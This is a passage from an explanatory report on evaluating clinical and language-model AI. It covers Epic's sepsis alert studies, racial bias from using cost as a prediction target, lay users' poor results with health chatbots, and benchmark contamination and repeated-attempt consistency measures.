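The two tests used different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. This definition left out cases that clinicians missed. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that the Michigan team considered less useful to patients.

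Formal criteria can also identify sepsis later than clinicians would treat it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. A model that correctly predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would therefore still be four hours behind the clinicians' average starting time for antibiotics.

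The timing of the predictions matters even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They kept the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
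|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that staff suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already acted. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that the data given to the model already contain part of the answer.

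Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC dropped too, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because there is less information about a patient early in the stay. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 over the same step, which is 0.06 more, and perhaps that difference came from its reliance on what doctors were doing. The method may also partly explain why the Epic model's AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. They used each patient's highest score in the permitted period, and patients without sepsis often had a longer period and so more chances to reach a high score.

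Since the AUC at a single hospital ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on timing, a difference in timing alone could explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. But patients also differ between hospitals, so timing may not be the whole cause. Patel and colleagues obtained separate results for each hospital in a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, and the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients probably have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it. The prevalence table above uses Michigan's sensitivity and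 specificity, which may not hold at a hospital with more sepsis.

Patel and colleagues pooled the external tests of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, all of it below Epic's range. The pooled figure rests on less evidence than its 922,754 patients suggest, because all of them came from the nine-hospital study or the two Michigan studies, which overlap in time. Epic's figures are not always too high. For its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, the company reported an AUC of 0.80 and outside researchers found 0.79.

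### What staff do with an alert

An accurate alert doesn't help if the doctor is already treating the patient. In the 2021 study, only 7% of patients with sepsis (183 people) were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. The model also sends repeated alerts for the same patient as the score changes. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6 would have needed 109 examinations to find one person who would develop sepsis within four hours. People who receive that many false alarms tend to start ignoring them.

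Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. That is a fair point, but Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic made a stronger argument by citing a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. After Kamran and colleagues published their results, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had reported benefits for patients.

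A model with a poor AUC can be useful if the hospital responds to it well. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to ordinary sepsis care or to the same care with an alert from Epic's model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The alert also notified a pharmacist, who may be responsible for much of the improvement. Elsewhere, a study that Kamran and colleagues cite found that the model did not speed up antibiotics.

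### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with one that adds up the results of many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition as its target, and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. At each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

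| Health system | Prevalence | AUC | Specificity | Predictive value | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

These AUCs are similar to Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86. The new model outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. The new version largely fixes the faults that Kamran and colleagues found in the first.

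Most alerts are still false, and the site with the highest AUC does not have the highest predictive value. MetroHealth's alerts are correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as at Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 50% of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct. The threshold needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more false alarms, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

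Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood-count result, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. All four sites had also tuned the model on their own records, so this was an easier test than a strict external validation, and the results don't show how an untuned copy would perform.

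The study compared the model's AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group for which it was notably worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. As with the X-ray models, equal AUCs would not rule out unequal error rates at the alert threshold.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives.

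### TREWS and the design of prospective studies

A retrospective study applies a model to old records, while a prospective study collects data as events happen, so the model cannot use information that would have arrived too late. But prospective studies differ greatly in what they can establish.

| Design | What researchers compare | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test: the model runs live but staff do not see its scores | Scores with later diagnoses | How staff would respond |
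| Validation in live use | Scores with later diagnoses | Whether the alerts changed the diagnoses |
| Cohort study | Outcomes of patients whom staff treated differently | Whether the patients differed in other ways |
| Before-and-after study | Outcomes before and after installation | What else changed in the meantime |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes with and without alerts, assigned by chance | Whether other hospitals would get the same result |

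The 2026 test of Epic's model took place in live use, so the alerts could affect the outcomes used to judge them. A patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so, making the alert look correct. Early treatment could also prevent organ failure and make a correct alert look false. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small. A silent test, with alerts hidden from staff, would have avoided it, but the hospitals already depended on an alarm and would not switch it off.

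*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) examined outcomes as well as accuracy. It followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts a doctor or nurse to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. The analysis focused on 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how their illness presented, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not.

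This design could show that the system flagged thousands of patients before treatment in ordinary hospitals, and that patients whose alerts got a quick response did better. Retrospective accuracy could not have established either finding. However, the design could not show that TREWS caused the difference in outcomes. Staff may confirm alerts faster on a calm ward, where patients get better care anyway, or when the signs of sepsis are clear and treatment is straightforward. Staff may also hurry to the patients most likely to die, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records.

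All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the comparison is between prompt and slow responses. It doesn't show how many would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS. Estimating that would require a group of patients whose doctors received no alerts.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Even a large external validation does not test whether a model's target is the right one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a score that helps hospitals choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor,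 who considered whether they should join the programme.

The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It did this well for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A hospital that tested the score's accuracy separately for each race, as researchers did to expose the errors in face analysis, would have found almost nothing wrong.

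Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The scores understated how sick Black patients were because hospitals and insurers spent less on them. A Black patient's care cost $1,801 a year less than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care and partly, the evidence suggests, because of how the health system treats Black patients.

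A hypothetical example shows why no test against cost could reveal this. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. If each has four conditions, they will cost $8,000 and $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both amounts perfectly ranks the white patient higher, and the Black patient would need at least six conditions to rank above them. Yet the algorithm's measured error is zero for each race. Testing it on more patients, at a second hospital or in a later year would not change that, as long as the test still compares predictions with spending.

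The worse algorithm can even score higher on the benchmark. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions, then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

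The first model ranks first on a leaderboard for predicting cost. This was close to actual practice, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same score. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. PBS reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the algorithm on a measure of health.

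The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra nursing would help most. Still, it is closer to the programme's purpose than spending is. The researchers found the error because they had medical records as well as claims, and so could test the algorithm against a different outcome. Epic's billing codes have a similar problem, since a model that reproduces them perfectly will also miss the cases that clinicians missed.

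### Should a benchmark justify deployment?

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying them. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on old data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. It calls for more prospective studies and for policies that reward developers for doing them.

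A test on old records was enough to show that the first Epic model was weak. A hospital choosing between the two versions could safely have relied on AUC, because the second version did better at all four sites. But AUC could not show whether the alarm would get antibiotics to patients sooner.

Cost and delay are the main reasons to resist a strict version of the rule. Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die, about the rate in the four health systems, and an alarm would reduce that to 9%. A randomised trial would need roughly 27,000 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With sepsis in 3.3% of encounters, it would have to follow more than 800,000 encounters, over three times as many as in the 2026 validation. Even that simpler study appeared more than three years after Epic released the revised model. By the time the results of a full trial were published, the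 company might be selling a third version, and patients would have gone without a working alarm in the meantime. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

This is a good argument against demanding a mortality trial for every update, but a weak one against prospective testing in general. A silent test takes little more than a few months of computing and record-keeping, and would have revealed the first model's false alarms before any nurse had to answer them. The Cleveland trial took only five months because it measured time to antibiotics instead of deaths. A hospital that has already decided to install an alarm can switch it on ward by ward in random order and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. Time to antibiotics is an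 imperfect substitute for measuring survival, particularly if many of the drugs go to people without an infection, so a trial that uses it should count those prescriptions too.

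## Health chatbots tested with and without human users

A sepsis alarm reads the patient's record by itself, but a health chatbot relies on someone without medical training to decide what to type and what to do about the answer. These chatbots are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. They do extremely well on medical exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini got 97.4% of a set of US licensing questions right. But an exam question already summarises the important facts.

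### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people use such models. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, was the best next step. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

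Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a next step and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

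The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone picks the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right next step about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 45%.

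The fall from 95% to 34% is partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be correct. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and about 39% of those were relevant. If each guess had an independent 39% chance of being relevant, a list of five would include a relevant condition 92% of the time. Scoring the choice of next step avoids this problem because each answer contains only one next step. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56%, about 12 points more than the people using them. This smaller gap matters more, since a patient can go to the right place without knowing the name of the illness.

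The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to role-play. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of these. One person playing a patient with gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

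Patients may not know which symptoms matter, but a doctor would ask about them. Bean and colleagues therefore expect a chatbot for the public to need something like a doctor's skill at interviewing patients.

The models also made mistakes. Some focused on a single word in the message that had little to do with the problem, and two gave a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages. But only the person told to get emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the detail a doctor would listen for, so the pair is at least as good an example of a user leaving out a key fact.

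Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions on the participants' final lists, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

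Users did not notice how little help they were getting. Those who had used GPT-4o gave no better answers than the control group, but were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Did exam questions or simulated patients predict the result?

Bean and colleagues tested whether a standard benchmark would have predicted users' poor results, using 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to users' results across scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

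The lack of a relationship is weaker evidence than the difference between the scores. There were only six exam questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points, and that much noise would hide a moderate correlation. The comparison also shows which scenarios were hard rather than which model is best. Because users of all three models did about equally badly, the study provides little evidence on whether exam rankings carry over to real users. Rankings do not always hold even between written tests. In the study that EMARKETER describes, Gemini led on exam questions, but GPT beat it by 88.0% to 79.3% on open-ended medical conversations.

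Simulated patients are a cheaper substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. People given the same scenario differed widely, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated runs were either all correct or all incorrect about the next step.

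The simulation also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble. When GPT-4o's simulated users were 10 points more accurate on the next step in one scenario than in another, its real users were only about 3 points more accurate. For naming conditions, simulated and real users' accuracy were unrelated. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the chatbot's performance and looked for its faults in the wrong scenarios.

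### The assumptions between a test and its use

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that a benchmark predicts results in use only if certain assumptions hold, and that its designers seldom state them. They divide these assumptions into two kinds by the data needed to check them. *Task assumptions* are about the conversation, for example that patients write the way the benchmark's questions are written, and anyone with a sample of real conversations can test them. *Outcome assumptions* are about what happens afterwards, for example that the user follows the advice. Testing these requires data on what people did.

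They write the difference between performance in use and on the benchmark as a sum, with one term for each assumption:

performance in use − benchmark performance = sum over assumptions of Γ(a)

Γ(a) is the change in performance when assumption a no longer holds. Raman and colleagues estimated each Γ(a) for Bean's study by dropping one assumption at a time.

| What is scored | Relevant condition named | Points lost | Assumption dropped |
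|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full description | 95% | – | – |
| Model's answer to one message in a patient's words | 83% | 12 | Patients describe a case as doctors do (task) |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 | A single message stands in for a conversation (task) |
| The person's own final answer | 34% | 30 | The model's answer is the final decision (outcome) |

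A benchmark that used patients' own messages and several turns of conversation could have revealed about half of the loss, 31 points. The other 30 points depend on what people did with correct information, so no set of questions and model answers could have revealed them.

Raman and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration. Dropping the assumptions in another order would give different values for each term, though the task total would stay at 31. The last step also includes the effect of list length, so the amount of good advice people discarded may be smaller than 30 points.

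They propose a *BenchmarkCard*, a form on which a benchmark's designers record who wrote the examples, whether each contains all the necessary facts, whether the test allows more than one message, who makes the final decision and what outcome counts. A hospital or company then marks which of these hold in its own setting. For Bean's scenarios and a public chatbot, the answer is "no" for almost every item and "partially" for whether the patient's account will be complete. The buyer tests the task assumptions first, because this takes only a small sample of real conversations, and pays for a trial only for the outcome assumptions that seem both doubtful and important.

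Raman and colleagues estimate that patients' vagueness lowered performance by 12 points and the back-and-forth of conversation lowered it by 19. To the objection that doctors already know patients are vague, they reply that knowing this is not enough to judge which problem is larger. Nobody has tried the forms, so it is unknown whether they would improve anyone's decisions.

### Newer models and trials in clinics

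Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using three models released that spring. By the end of 2026 these models were more than two and a half years old and far behind the best ones. Newer models score higher on exams and often reason at length before answering. That should reduce narrow or contradictory replies, but it does not tell the model about symptoms the user never mentioned.

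Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. The closest attempt is a Chinese trial in which 6,360 people used either DeepSeek or a search engine to assess common illnesses. According to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public.

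Raman and colleagues also cite an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues as evidence of a gap between testing and use. In February 2025, Tiller's team asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay (2026), experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. However, the audit did not involve users, and Patient Safety Learning (2026) notes that the researchers designed the prompts to push the models towards misinformation. As a stress test, the audit is useful for finding subjects that chatbots handle badly, but the 49.6% figure does not estimate how often they mislead the public.

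Two trials in African clinics are more informative, although the users were health workers. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after reading comments from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. Because of a software error, only 491 visits have usable ratings. The team also ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

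The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia.

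A reviewer who has only the notes can judge whether a plan fits them, but cannot know what the health worker failed to ask or write down. The model also lacked this information. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Like Bean's participants, the health workers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They followed about a third of the suggestions, and were barely better than chance at choosing those that brought the plan closer to the doctor's.

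*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an LLM built into the record system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The odds of a good rating from reviewers were about 1.7 times as high for the assisted officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

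That result does not rule out a modest benefit. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, and detecting a small change in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. At four US cents per patient, even a small benefit might be worth having. The trial does show that better paperwork is poor evidence of healthier patients. Both African studies tested the assumption that the two go together.

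Other results are more encouraging. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on test cases. Those with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise implausible suggestions, so they avoid many of the problems Bean's participants had.

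Better design can also help people who lack that training. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that leads patients through a fixed series of steps before an appointment, beginning with questions about their health. The 802 American participants used either this chatbot or one built on the same LLM with minimal instructions. The structured version's replies fitted the patient's circumstances 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the plain one. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the procedure around it. The study cannot show whether patients were better off than if they had written their own list, because everyone used a chatbot and the study did not follow them into the consultation.

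### Typos, tone and gender cues

Real messages also contain spelling mistakes, slang and hesitation. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether these affect the medical advice LLMs give. They altered patient messages in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged, such as adding typos or extra spaces, making the language uncertain or dramatic, and swapping or removing signs of the patient's gender. They then asked four LLMs, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or be given a resource such as a laboratory test.

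All nine changes made the models more likely to recommend that patients manage at home, by 7 to 9 percent according to MIT News. Colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for women, and the difference persisted when the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

The change is worrying because it shifts the advice towards too little care rather than varying it at random. People who write hesitantly or with mistakes, who often have less education or a different first language, would more often stay at home when they need a doctor. A test that uses only well-written messages would miss this failure of robustness, and an average over all patients would hide the unfairness it causes.

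The way a case is presented can affect doctors as well as models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares LLMs with human experts on 800 altered cases. The models were more sensitive to changes in gender and style, while the experts were more sensitive to changes in format, such as whether they read a conversation or a summary.

*MIRA* (2026) varies the language, tone and apparent health knowledge in 60 low-risk questions. It compared the resulting prompts with posts from Reddit and the Chinese site Xiaohongshu and found that they still differed from real users' messages. It also tested an added instruction meant to stop the models giving some users less detailed information. The instruction helped with some models but worsened DeepSeek's results on one measure.

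### Changing only who the patient is

In studies that compare error rates between groups, such as the chest X-ray studies, the groups may differ in how ill they are. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this problem by submitting the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient. Any systematic difference in the advice must then come from the description.

The largest study of this kind, Omar and colleagues' *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions, one with no label and 31 with labels such as "Black", "homeless" or "high income", and the models gave more than 1.7 million answers in total. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They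 were also more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients labelled as high income.

*Robust or Suggestible?* applied the method to predicting drug side effects, using reports from the US Food and Drug Administration. The patient descriptions differed in education, marital status, employment, insurance, language, housing and religion, none of which should change the prediction. GPT-4o and a smaller medical model often predicted higher risk for disadvantaged patients, such as those with little education or unstable housing.

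Swap tests need a baseline, because a chatbot may change its advice even when given the identical case twice. If repeating the case changes the advice in 60 cases out of 1,000, and replacing "man" with "woman" changes it in 90, the swap accounts for only about 30 of the changes. The direction of the changes also matters, because if half are towards more care and half towards less, the model is unstable but treats men and women alike on average.

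Swapping a label can also change the right answer. Abdominal pain calls for a pregnancy test in a young woman but not in a young man, so researchers have to choose cases in which the attribute is irrelevant. A model that passes a swap test may still serve some groups worse, because the test keeps the rest of the description the same, while real people from those groups may describe their symptoms differently or leave out different details.

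### AI against doctors on simulated cases

Some of the strongest results in favour of medical AI come from tests in which the system has to gather the facts itself. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which MAI-DxO and generalist doctors each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
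|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors could use reference materials on the hard cases, so the comparison was fairer than a test of memory would have been. The result on emergency cases matters more for everyday medicine, because very few patients have the kind of illness that journals publish as a diagnostic puzzle. The system also had to work out what to ask, and an exam score would not have shown that it could. Many of the conversations in Bean's study went wrong at that step.

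The design does not include a human patient. In the version Microsoft published in 2025, another language model held the case record and released each finding when asked, so the system never had to deal with someone who forgot when the pain began, misunderstood a question or stopped replying. The researchers scored the system's diagnosis directly, so no one had to be persuaded by it. In Raman and colleagues' terms, the study relaxes the assumption that all the facts arrive in one message, but it still assumes that the system receives accurate answers and that its conclusion is the final decision.

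A hospital could meet some of these conditions by having a nurse enter the findings and letting the system's diagnosis stand unless a doctor objects. Bean and colleagues cite a study that gives some support for relying on the software this much, in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. But someone deciding at home whether to call an ambulance must both supply the facts and act. Researchers could test whether MAI-DxO would help in that situation by substituting it for GPT-4o in Bean's experiment, with the same ten scenarios and a control group free to use the NHS website.

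## Language models in 2026: consistency and real work

The chatbots in Bean's study did well on medical exam questions, but an exam score is evidence of skill only if the model had not already seen the questions in training. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, where researchers often publish benchmarks with their answers. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. A model that can solve 70% of problems without having memorised the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, will score 76% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70).

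### Contamination and practice

Two early checks used GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. In 2024 the data company Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Some models scored several points lower on these than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of the time lost very little. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in the original problems. Accuracy varied from one version to the next, and fell when the numbers changed. Models now solve nearly all problems of this kind, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

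A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score without leaking any test questions, by training the model on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper. They found that newer models beat older ones on benchmarks of arithmetic and general knowledge, even when trained with the same amount of computing power. Most of that advantage disappeared once they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later used the same method to make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

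SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark to have become unreliable. It uses 500 programming problems to test whether models can fix faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers stop too. Leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that more than half had faulty tests, which could reject a correct fix. Because memorised fixes raise scores and faulty tests lower them, a gain of a few points was no longer clear evidence that a model had become better at fixing faults.

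### One question, six attempts

New questions avoid contamination for a while, but they do not show whether a model that answered correctly once would do so again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure this.

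The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill at what should be the same difficulty, though the answers may differ. In one family, the first question asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and another asks for the colour of every vowel. Google has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private to limit contamination.

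Kelly and colleagues gave each question to each model six times, without tools such as web search. If c of the n attempts are right, the model's ordinary accuracy on that question, called pass@1, is c ÷ n. Two other measures consider k attempts drawn at random from the n:

pass@k = chance that at least one of the k is right = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = chance that all k are right = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

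C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The two measures move in opposite directions as k grows, since more attempts make one success likelier and a clean record less likely. For six attempts and k = 4 they come to:

| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
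| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |

If five of six attempts are right, a draw of four is all correct only when the wrong attempt is one of the two left out, which happens a third of the time. This is lower than the (5/6)⁴ = 48% chance that a model that is right five times in six gets four in a row. But such a model will sometimes get all six attempts right and score 100%, and over many questions its high and low scores average out to that same 48%.

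The family versions multiply across the four questions:

family pass@k = 1 − product of (1 − pass@k) over the four questions

family pass^k = product of pass^k over the four questions

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times. Its average accuracy is 95.8% and its family pass@4 is 100%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33.3%, because one wrong answer out of 24 lowers that score by two thirds.

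### What 16 right answers in a row require

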